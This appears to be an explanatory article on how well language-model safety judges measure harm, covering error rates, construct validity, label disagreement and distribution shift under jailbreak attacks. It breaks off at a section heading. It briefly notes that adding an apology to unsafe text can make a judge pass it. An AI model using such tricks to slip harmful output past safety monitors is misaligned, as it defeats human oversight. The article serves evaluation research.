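# Validity of language-model judges for safety evaluation across text, code, images, audio, video and robot action

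## What an automated safety judge is and how its errors are counted

An automated safety judge is a language model that reads material from another AI system and returns a verdict on whether it is harmful. Testers use judges because a single round of safety testing can yield thousands of responses, more than people can read in the time available. Most published figures on how often AI systems behave harmfully now rest on these verdicts. The earliest judges read chat text, but testers now also apply them to computer code, logs of what software agents did, images, sound, video and the movements of robots. Whether the verdicts measure harm in each case is a question of validity, the degree to which verdicts support the conclusions people draw from them.

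A tester sends a request to the system under test, which produces an output. The judge receives that output and a policy, which is a written definition of harm, and returns a verdict. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues give an example in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. A user asked a chatbot whether melatonin, a sleep aid, was safe for a ten-year-old. The chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks, but did not mention seeing a medical professional. The judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, applied a policy against regulated advice and found a violation.

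Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, represent the judge as a function J that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. They define a second function, s, that gives the right answer under the definition of harm the tester cares about. Testers run J but want to know s. Because they can seldom observe s, they compare J with labels from human raters instead.

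The tester then combines the verdicts, usually into an attack success rate, the share of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that the judge counts as successful. Such rates appear throughout research papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists decisions that such results inform, including whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it. Models are compared by their counts of verdicts, so errors in the verdicts can affect these decisions.

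### Types of judge and verdict

A judge can be a general chat model prompted for the task or a classifier trained for it. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, define a judge as one model combined with one prompt, so changing either makes a new judge. They tried 37 chat models with five prompt designs and found that the best prompt depended heavily on the model. A tester can give a chat model any written policy. Trained classifiers are less flexible. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is designed to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and Google's ShieldGemma "yes" or "no", so Biskupski and Kleber had to adapt their prompts to these labels.

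A system can also judge itself. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to real users. Claude then generates a verdict on whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. This method monitors a model in use to find individual cases, whereas a safety test uses the same sort of verdict to estimate a rate.

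Verdicts come as a yes or no, or as a score on a scale. A scale holds more information, but the tester must choose a cut-off before counting anything. *MUSE*, a 2026 platform for testing models on several kinds of material, uses a general model, GPT-5.2, to sort responses into five levels. *MUSE* warns against reading its results as binary. A 71% refusal rate does not mean that the system complied fully in the other 29% of cases, because unresponsive answers have their own category.

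Sometimes a judge returns no verdict. In the human check of the *MUSE* judge, content filters blocked 30 of 170 responses before the judge could label them. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three OpenAI reasoning models from their study for the same reason. If filters block the worst material most often, leaving out the blocked cases will make the tested system look safer than it is.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues formally introduced the use of a chat model as a judge, for general questions about writing, mathematics and knowledge, and noted biases in its verdicts. Late that year, Meta released the first Llama Guard, a classifier for both users' requests and models' replies. HarmBench, a 2024 set of standard tests for harmful behaviour, came with its own trained judge. According to *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), HarmBench's developers checked that judge on 600 human-labelled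 samples. StrongREJECT, also from 2024, introduced a graded score for how specific and convincing a harmful answer was, because earlier judges had counted many useless answers as successes.

### One judge and 1,000 responses

Suppose a judge reads 1,000 responses, of which 50 are truly harmful. It flags 80% of the harmful responses and passes 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
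|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| Truly harmless | 95 false alarms | 855 correct passes | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it passes, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it judges correctly, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. The tester, who sees only the verdicts, reports a harm rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%.

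Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time but find no harm. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged items at random at their usual rate. For the table, it is 0.05 × 0.135 + 0.95 × 0.865, or about 0.83. The judge's kappa is then about 0.39, while a judge that never flags anything gets zero.

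This problem occurs in published checks of judges. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a small judge had to name the type of risk in 54 cases. It matched the human label in 45 of them (83.3%), but always giving the most common label would have matched 44, and the judge's kappa was only 0.27. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether keeping a memory between tasks leads AI agents into unsafe responses. Across 855 cases, the judge caught all 81 that a human annotator had marked as harmful and raised 80 false alarms. It was therefore right 775 times, one more than a judge that passed everything would have been. Kappa was about 0.62 for the actual judge and would be zero for one that passed everything. Even so, the judge marked about 19% of cases as harmful, twice the human figure of 9.5%.

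### Why rare harm inflates the reported rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that a tester should expect to report:

reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 13.5%. False alarms contribute 9.5 percentage points and correctly detected harm contributes 4. If the system under test never did anything harmful, the same judge would still flag 10% of cases.

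A judge's false alarms matter more as systems improve. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists a rate of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help with chemical weapons, and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A judge with a specificity of 0.90 would be expected to produce higher figures than these, because it wrongly flags about 10% of harmless responses. To measure a rate near 1%, a tester needs either a judge that wrongly flags well under 1% of harmless responses or a way to correct for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to estimate those error rates on a small labelled sample and build them into the statistical test.

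Researchers often check judges on balanced sets, in which half the cases are harmful. If the judge from the table graded 500 harmful and 500 harmless responses, its precision would rise from 30% to 89% and its kappa from 0.39 to 0.70, although its behaviour had not changed. The F1 score, an average of precision and recall that Biskupski and Kleber use to rank judges, would rise from 0.43 to 0.84. Recall and specificity would stay the same, so they are better for predicting how a judge will do on another test, though only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

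Eiras and colleagues tested four trained judges on 100 responses, half of which three people had judged harmful by majority vote. The last two columns below apply the judges' error rates to a system that responds harmfully 5% of the time.

| Judge | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases flagged | Expected reported rate | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 16% | 30% |
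| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 16% | 30% |
| HarmBench judge | 12% | 22% | 25% | 17% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 12% | 21% |

ShieldGemma's reported harm rate is the closest to the true rate, even though it misses half of the harmful responses, because its misses and false alarms partly cancel in the total. A rate that looks about right is therefore weak evidence that a judge is flagging the right responses. The error rates used here are also imprecise. A false-alarm rate of 12%, for example, means six responses out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 24%.

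### Denominators and comparisons

Error rates are easy to misread when the denominator is unclear. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6% for its judge, which is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses checked, including the harmless ones. The published precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the 270 were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses. The published false-alarm rate of 3.7% is likewise 10 false alarms divided by all 270 responses. Only about 75 responses were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of them.

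A judge's measured error rate also depends on the reference it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% is recall measured against another model, so harm that both models miss is not counted. Human labels are a more reliable reference, though people also disagree with one another. At one boundary on the *MUSE* scale, the judge agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.61, and people agreed with one another at 0.56. At another boundary, the figures were 0.57 and 0.69.

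A judge's errors can distort a comparison between two systems even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems each respond harmfully half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected reported rates of harm are 46% and 60%, so the second system looks less safe even though the true rates are equal. The gap arises because the judge catches 76% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

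Attack success rates also differ in what they count as an attempt. Some researchers collect many responses to each request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison between a method with 392 responses per request and one with a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. More responses also create more chances for a false alarm. With ten harmless responses per request and independent errors, the judge from the table would count 65% of requests as successful attacks. Errors on the same request probably tend to repeat, which would lower that figure, but the extra responses would still inflate the success rate.

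### What the judge receives

The table of 1,000 responses applies to any material once a verdict exists. Modalities, the forms that the material can take, differ in how much of the case the judge receives. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) includes text, images, code and mixtures of these among a judge's possible inputs. A judge may receive the material itself, a written description of it, or a log that the system under test at least partly wrote.

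| Modality | What the judge receives | What may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The text itself, often with the request | Who will read it, and why |
| Code | The source text itself | What the program does when it runs |
| Action log | The agent's own messages and tool calls, with the results that the tools returned | Changes that no tool result records |
| Image | The image, if the judge accepts images; otherwise a caption | Details that the caption leaves out |
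| Sound | The recording, if the judge accepts audio; otherwise a transcript | Tone of voice, background noise |
| Video | Often a sample of still frames, or a description | Events between the frames |
| Physical movement | A written plan, a video, or positions from a simulator | Force, contact, objects out of view |

### Where the harm can sit

Whether a gap of this kind matters depends on where the harm is. If the material itself is harmful, as with a threat or a working recipe for a poison, a judge that receives the full text has enough information to assess it.

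Whether material is harmful can also depend on its context. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug, where an answer meant to be harmless carries a high risk of unintended harm. Similarly, in the melatonin example, the child's age is in the question, so a judge that is given only the answer could miss what makes it risky. The relevant context may be the user's earlier messages, the law in a particular place, or a picture next to a caption.

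In other cases, the harm is in the effects of the system's actions. An agent that deletes the wrong customer's records may leave a log of polite, ordinary sentences, and a robot can follow a sensible written plan and still knock a pan of hot oil off the stove. To find this harm, a tester has to check the files, accounts or objects afterwards, or give the judge reliable evidence about them.

Harm in the material is the easiest of these to score by machine, and that can influence what testers choose to measure. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards properties that a machine scores easily and away from the property they set out to measure. The guidance deals mainly with tests of capability,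 but the warning also applies to safety tests. For example, a tester who wants to know whether an agent damages its users' data may end up measuring whether its messages sound dangerous.

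## Validity, reliability and agreement with human raters

Most papers that report a harm rate from a judge justify it by showing that the judge's verdicts match most of the labels people gave to a sample of responses, marking each as harmful or harmless. The researchers then use the judge to measure harm in thousands of responses that nobody has labelled. They assume that the labels capture harm and that the unlabelled responses resemble the sample. They also assume that the judge matches the labels because it responds to harm, but it could be responding to something that usually accompanies harm, such as length and detail.

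### Kinds of validity

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, use measurement theory, which social scientists developed for measuring abstract properties, to examine language-model judges. The theory separates four levels. For a safety judge, the background concept is everything that people mean by harm. The tester narrows this to a definition, usually a written policy, and then builds a measure from the judge, its prompt and its scale, which produces scores. Errors can enter at each step. For example, if the policy leaves out dangerous medical advice, a judge that applies it perfectly will still miss that harm.

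Random error makes a judge return different verdicts on the same response, which lowers its reliability. Checking a judge's consistency will not reveal systematic error, which pushes verdicts in the same direction every time and lowers validity. For example, a judge that passes every response containing an apology will repeat that mistake on each run.

The construct is the property the tester wants to measure, which here is harm under a stated definition. Chehbouni and colleagues use seven kinds of construct validity from Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's work on fairness.

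| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example with a safety judge |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The results look plausible | Testers read 20 verdicts and find them sensible |
| Content | The measure covers all relevant parts of the construct | The policy covers bad medical advice as well as weapons |
| Convergent | The results agree with other measures of the construct | Verdicts match the labels of trained raters |
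| Discriminant | The results do not reflect some other construct | Adding an apology to a harmful answer does not change the verdict |
| Predictive | The results predict related outcomes | Systems with higher harm rates cause more incidents after release |
| Hypothesis | The results fit what researchers already know | Removing a model's safety training raises its harm rate |
| Consequential | Using the results has acceptable effects | Developers who train on the verdicts do not end up with a model that refuses ordinary health questions |

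Early work on judges relied mainly on convergent validity. Chehbouni and colleagues question the discriminant validity of safety judges in particular, because other researchers have found that adding an apology to unsafe text can lead a judge to pass it.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested the convergent and discriminant validity of five safety benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own requests and automated scorer, and all five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers. They collected responses from 13 open models and ran every scorer on every set of responses. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer marked 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's requests as unsafe, and the JailbreakBench scorer marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer to a forbidden request,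 while JailbreakBench counts only answers with specific harmful details. Each scorer may be applying its own definition correctly, so a harm rate means little unless the reader knows how the scorer defines harm.

They then ranked the models separately for each category of harm. If the scores capture fraud, for example, two benchmarks should rank the models similarly on fraud, and those rankings should be closer than a single benchmark's rankings for fraud and for other harms. Only four of ten categories passed this test. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The analysis is exploratory because it covers only 13 models. The benchmarks did better on hypothesis validity, because two of the three models altered to stop them refusing requests stayed among the four least safe in every comparison.

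### What human labels capture

Agreement with human labels is only useful if the labels are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a set of human ratings of news summaries that researchers often use to check judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5. Later papers gave their judges different scales and definitions of fluency, and one gave no definition. A high correlation between the human and judge ratings does not establish what either set measures.

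Raters may also lack the knowledge to recognise harm. Burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell. A rater who does not know this may label advice to cook on a charcoal grill in the kitchen as harmless, and a judge that flags the advice will then appear to raise a false alarm. Adding raters or judges will not help if they have the same gap in knowledge. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that agreement among judges is not agreement with experts or any independent ground truth. Its judges agreed closely on scores for defence but much less on scores for harm.

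Careful, well-informed raters can still disagree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where one rater could reasonably give more than one answer, sometimes because the rater lacks context and sometimes because the definition is incomplete. The chatbot's advice about melatonin for a ten-year-old has both problems. The rater does not know whether the child takes other medicines, and a policy against regulated advice may not specify whether general encouragement counts.

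Most labelling tasks force raters to choose one answer, which discards information. Suppose that 100 people must decide whether a response is harmful, and 60 choose yes. Those 60 may consider yes the only reasonable answer, while the other 40 consider no the only one. Alternatively, 20 people may be sure of yes while 80 find both answers reasonable and split evenly between them. The count is 60 to 40 either way, but the share of people who would accept yes as reasonable is 60% in the first case and 100% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable.

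Forced-choice rating, in which raters must pick one answer, affects which judge a tester selects, because people and models resolve doubtful cases differently. Raters can instead mark every answer they find reasonable, which is called multiple-answer rating here. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings could lead to one that performed 31% worse than a judge selected using multiple-answer ratings. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge of toxicity under multiple-answer rating ranked second from last under forced choice.

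These results depend partly on simulation because the human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they tried a range of values. Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it. Where forced-choice labels already exist, they found that collecting both types of rating on about 100 cases recovered most of the benefit.

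### Whether harm exists apart from human judgement

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, applies a stricter standard than agreement with human raters. Under this standard, which comes from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the construct it measures exists and causes the responses. No judge can meet that standard if there is no fact about what is harmful. Some would object that harm is whatever people judge to be harmful, so validity can only mean agreement with people. Khan and Hadfield-Menell partly accept that premise. They write that in many cases no objective label exists and that testers must infer harm from signs such as actionable detail.

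The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. Carbon monoxide can kill people whatever raters think, but whether a joke about a religion is hateful depends much more on people's judgements, which differ between groups. A tester can still measure something definite, such as whether most members of a named group would call the joke hateful under a given policy. The tester should then report the result as that group's judgement.

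Even if human judgement defines the construct, agreement with human raters on a sample is not enough to show that a judge is valid. A judge could match the raters' labels by responding to swear words, but fail on polite insults that the same people would call hateful. Chehbouni and colleagues add that judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so relying on them can hide important disagreements.

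### What agreement and consistency establish

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general tasks in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs again, but they also favoured answers by position. When every pair appeared in both orders, their choices departed from an even split between positions by 19 and 13 percentage points. A safety judge that reads one response at a time cannot have this bias, but it could have another that is just as stable, such as leniency towards polite text.

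Norman and colleagues found that about 85% raw agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common answers and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. A judge's rank also varied between tests. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels mark the objectively correct answer.

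Agreement is weak evidence that a judge is valid if a much simpler rule can achieve it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to check judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and short runs of letters. On the four sets that consist of paired answers, the predictors chose the labelled answer 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Runs of letters carry some meaning, so part of this success may come from content.

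Attempts to remove clues such as answer length can create new ones. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from succeeding by preferring longer answers, but Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer was the right choice in about 60% of its pairs.

Safety labels can have the same weakness. If every harmless example in a set is a refusal and every harmful one is a full answer, a rule that looks for refusals will score 100%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that on R-Judge, a set of agent logs, always answering "unsafe" without reading the logs scored higher than five of the models tested. Comparing a judge with the best simple rule exposes this kind of problem.

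Reliability statistics from educational testing can mislead in a different way, by describing the test material instead of the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examines one called KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of responses:

KR-20 = [K ÷ (K − 1)] × [1 − (sum of p × (1 − p)) ÷ (variance of total scores)]

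K is the number of items on the checklist, and p is the share of responses that the judge credits with a given item. The formula does not use the correct answers.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts and so knew the correct marks. KR-20, a reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have scored about the same, so the 0.52 is not evidence that the judge marked poorly. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A harm checklist would also give a low KR-20 if all the responses were about equally harmful, even if every mark was right.

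The other two statistics have similar problems. A scorer that never errs got only 0.54 to 0.68 on the dependability index. It got 0.75 to 0.85 on Livingston–Lewis accuracy, because that statistic treats the choice of checklist items as a source of error.

Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or a test that varies the judge's instructions. Using correct labels, Zhu found that the judge credited 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These rates exclude 30 of the 210 answers, for which the judge's output was unusable. Counting those as errors would raise the overall error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%. The study covers one judge and no safety material, but its argument about the formulas does not depend on the choice of judge or material.

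### Testing whether verdicts follow the construct

Chen and colleagues propose a more direct test, which is to edit a case and see whether the verdict responds as it should. A valid judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the construct unchanged and changes its verdict when an edit alters the construct. They define two measures:

- Invariance, S, is the probability that the verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct.
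- Sensitivity, R, is the probability that the verdict changes after an edit that alters the construct.

Whether an edit preserves or alters the construct depends on what the edit changes and on the policy, not on the edit's size. Deleting the word "not" can turn a warning into dangerous advice, while a complete rewrite may leave the danger unchanged. Making a rude answer polite preserves the construct under a policy on physical danger but alters it under a policy on tone.

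S and R come from different edits, so a judge's score on one does not limit its score on the other. A judge that always answers "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A simple average would give both judges 0.5. Taking the lower value would give both 0, but it would also give 0.5 to both a judge with S = 0.9 and R = 0.5 and one with S = 0.5 and R = 0.9. The first often misses real changes, while the second often changes its verdict after mere rewording. Chen and colleagues therefore report both values.

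Researchers tested seven judges across four domains. The construct was scientific overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. An edit might change "may improve performance in this basin" to "may improve performance in all basins". One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was the original, whether either one overclaimed. Any two of them agreed on about 85% of the 478 sentence pairs. Exclusions left 246 edits that altered the construct and 96 that preserved it.

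The judges graded each sentence on a scale. Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that S, the share of edits that should have made no difference and after which the judge kept its verdict, was at least 0.90. Comparing judges at similar values of S is fairer because a judge can often raise R, the share of edits that should have changed its verdict and did, by changing its verdict more readily. On average, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319.

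| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Average of seven judges | 0.945 | 0.319 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge but also the least repeatable, giving the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time. Judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" in place of "some", 45% of the time, but the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time. Some of the low sensitivity may come from coarse grading, since a judge could detect a small change and still give the same grade. These figures apply to scientific overclaiming and do not estimate how safety judges would perform, but testers can use the same method for harm.

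### A safety example

The charcoal grill gives a simple set of edits.

| Version | Text | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | During a power cut, you can cook on a charcoal grill in the kitchen. | Yes |
| Reworded | If the electricity goes off, a charcoal grill in the kitchen will do for cooking. | Yes |
| One word changed | During a power cut, you can cook on a charcoal grill in the garden. | No |

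A valid judge flags both kitchen versions and passes the garden version. A judge that flags all three may be reacting to the mention of charcoal, and one that passes all three has missed the danger. Both of these judges have S = 1 and R = 0 on this example. A judge that passed the kitchen versions and flagged the garden version would have S = 1 and R = 1 despite being wrong every time, because R counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction. Testers therefore need to report recall and specificity as well.

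People also need to confirm what each edit does. Chen and colleagues' model lengthened some sentences with phrases meant to be neutral, such as "as is well known". In the first batch of 46, most annotators thought that about two-thirds of the edits had changed how far the claim went. In the grill example, adding "with a window open" may not remove the danger, because an open window may not clear the gas. Testers can also edit the wording of the policy, or compare two robot scenes that differ in one object.

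Sensitivity limits how accurate a judge can be on matched pairs of this kind. If its verdict is the same for a harmful text and its harmless twin, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. If the verdict changes, at most two are right. Averaged over many pairs, this gives:

recall + specificity ≤ 1 + R

A safety judge with an R of 0.32 that flagged 90% of the harmful texts could therefore pass at most 42% of their harmless twins. It could still have high recall and specificity on an ordinary test set, where harmful and harmless responses usually differ in many ways.

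## Judging prose under conditions the judge was not checked on

Testers measure a judge's recall and specificity on one set of responses and then use the judge on others. A difference between the two sets, called a distribution shift, can change how often the judge is right. For example, several groups have compared the verdicts of HarmBench's trained classifier with human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that the classifier was right on 90% of the 596 labelled responses in HarmBench's own validation set. *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports 78% on a separate set of expert-labelled responses. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, recorded 45%, worse than guessing, on one model's answers to harmful requests.

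Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges are on average only slightly better than a coin flip when used to measure how well models resist attempts to obtain harmful answers. If that were true of safety testing in general, many published attack success rates would mean very little. But other studies from 2026 found close agreement between judges and people. Agreement depends largely on which responses people labelled and what they counted as harmful.

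### Three kinds of shift

Schwinn and colleagues separate three shifts by their cause:

- Attack shift comes from the method of obtaining a harmful answer. Testers often alter a request to get past a model's safety training, and an altered request can produce garbled or unusual text, unlike the harmful answers on which developers trained the judge.
- Model shift occurs when testers check a judge on one model's responses and use it on another model that phrases things differently.
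- Data shift comes from the subject matter. Subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, for example.

These shifts can change which judge looks best. JailbreakBench compared six candidates and chose Llama 3 70B, a general chat model, over the HarmBench classifier. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) chose the classifier instead. Two members of its research team labelled 2,000 responses from four models without knowing which model or method had produced each one, and the classifier was about as accurate as the team's own prompt for Llama 3 70B.

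Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, looked for attack and model shift on a much larger scale, running the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's trained judge on 5.27 million responses from 25 models. The HarmBench classifier generally gave higher attack success rates, as expected, because StrongREJECT defines success more strictly. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attack methods and 24 for some models, so the choice of judge can change rankings. Nobody labelled these responses, so the gap does not show which judge was wrong.

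Beyer and colleagues re-examined one comparison that has human labels, between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. The automated judge rated about 88% of o1's responses and 79% of Claude's as safe, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% as safe, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). The judge underestimated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5. The judge's figures are approximate because Beyer and colleagues read them off a chart.

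### The coin-flip study

Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and sent them to four open models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They submitted the requests directly and also used four methods that altered them. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and another used a judge's scores to guide its search.

People then labelled 6,642 of the responses on a five-level scale from explicit refusal (level 1) to full compliance (level 5). Level 3 or above counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and workers from Labelbox, a data-labelling company, labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-question quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

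Of the labelled responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages, but its counts are clear, and it reports that labels became rarer towards the harmful end of the scale.

The study compared the human labels with verdicts from four trained judges: Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Schwinn and colleagues measured accuracy on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and method. Many of the results were close to the 50% that guessing would give, and the paper gives the overall average as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

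The shifts also interacted. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. A tester who measures an attack method's effect on one model therefore cannot assume it will be the same on another.

A judge with poor accuracy may simply have its cut-off between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. To check for this, Schwinn and colleagues also measured AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge that scores at random has 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method, so no cut-off could make it a good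 judge of those responses.

Accuracy also varied widely between requests. Schwinn and colleagues propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that the judges handled best, with an average accuracy of 70%. This should make verdicts more dependable, but it leaves out the harms that judges recognise least well. Testers would still need people or a better judge to measure those harms.

### What labelling only flagged responses does to the figures

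StrongREJECT's judge first scored every response, and people labelled only those it flagged, so the 6,642 responses were not a random sample. The researchers filtered the responses first because most attempts to obtain harmful answers fail, and labelling everything would have spent most of the budget on plain refusals.

This choice pulls the accuracy figures towards 50%. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would flag every response in the sample, so it would be right on exactly half of the balanced subset, however accurate it was on unfiltered responses. A judge that flagged 90% of the subset could be right at most 60% of the time. The four judges' low accuracy may therefore partly reflect their similarity to StrongREJECT. AUROC has no such limit, because it depends on how the judge ranks responses within the sample. JailJudge's low AUROC is therefore better evidence of a real weakness,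 though ranking is harder when StrongREJECT has flagged all the responses as harmful.

A judge can do well on all responses taken together and no better than chance on the flagged ones. Suppose that 10,000 responses consist of 9,000 plain refusals, 780 harmless responses that look harmful and 220 harmful ones. The judge passes every refusal and guesses on the rest.

| | Number | Judge flags | Judge is right |
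|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
| Harmless but look harmful | 780 | 390 | 390 |
| Harmful | 220 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |

The judge is right 95% of the time overall and 50% of the time on the 1,000 responses that look harmful. Its precision is 22% on both sets, because it flags none of the refusals as harmful. High overall accuracy therefore does little to show that an attack success rate is reliable, since that rate counts only flagged responses. Schwinn and colleagues' sample exaggerates how often judges are wrong, but it covers the verdicts that determine attack success rates.

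Nobody labelled the harmful responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study cannot estimate how many there were or whether the other judges would have caught them. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which arises when doctors give a definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. StrongREJECT had already recognised the harmful responses in the sample, and they may be easier to detect than the ones it missed. If so, the study could overstate the other judges' recall and understate their specificity.

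The labels also measure willingness to comply rather than harm itself, so labellers could mark a response as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice or its code would not run. If they had required working content, the harmful share would have been at most 22%. The four judges use their own definitions, so some of their apparent errors are probably disagreements about what counts as harmful. For example, HarmBench's rules do not count vague or very short answers as harmful, while level 3 of the labelling scale, which counts as harmful, includes incomplete instructions. The scale is also unclear here, because level 2, which counts as harmless, includes responses that give incomplete information.

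Even with these limits, the study shows that false alarms can change which attack method looks strongest. On Gemma 3 1B, the method that generated the most responses had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers adjusted each rate for the judge's precision. That adjustment is rough because a request with many flagged responses is more likely to have produced at least one harmful answer than a request with one flagged response.

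### Combining several judges

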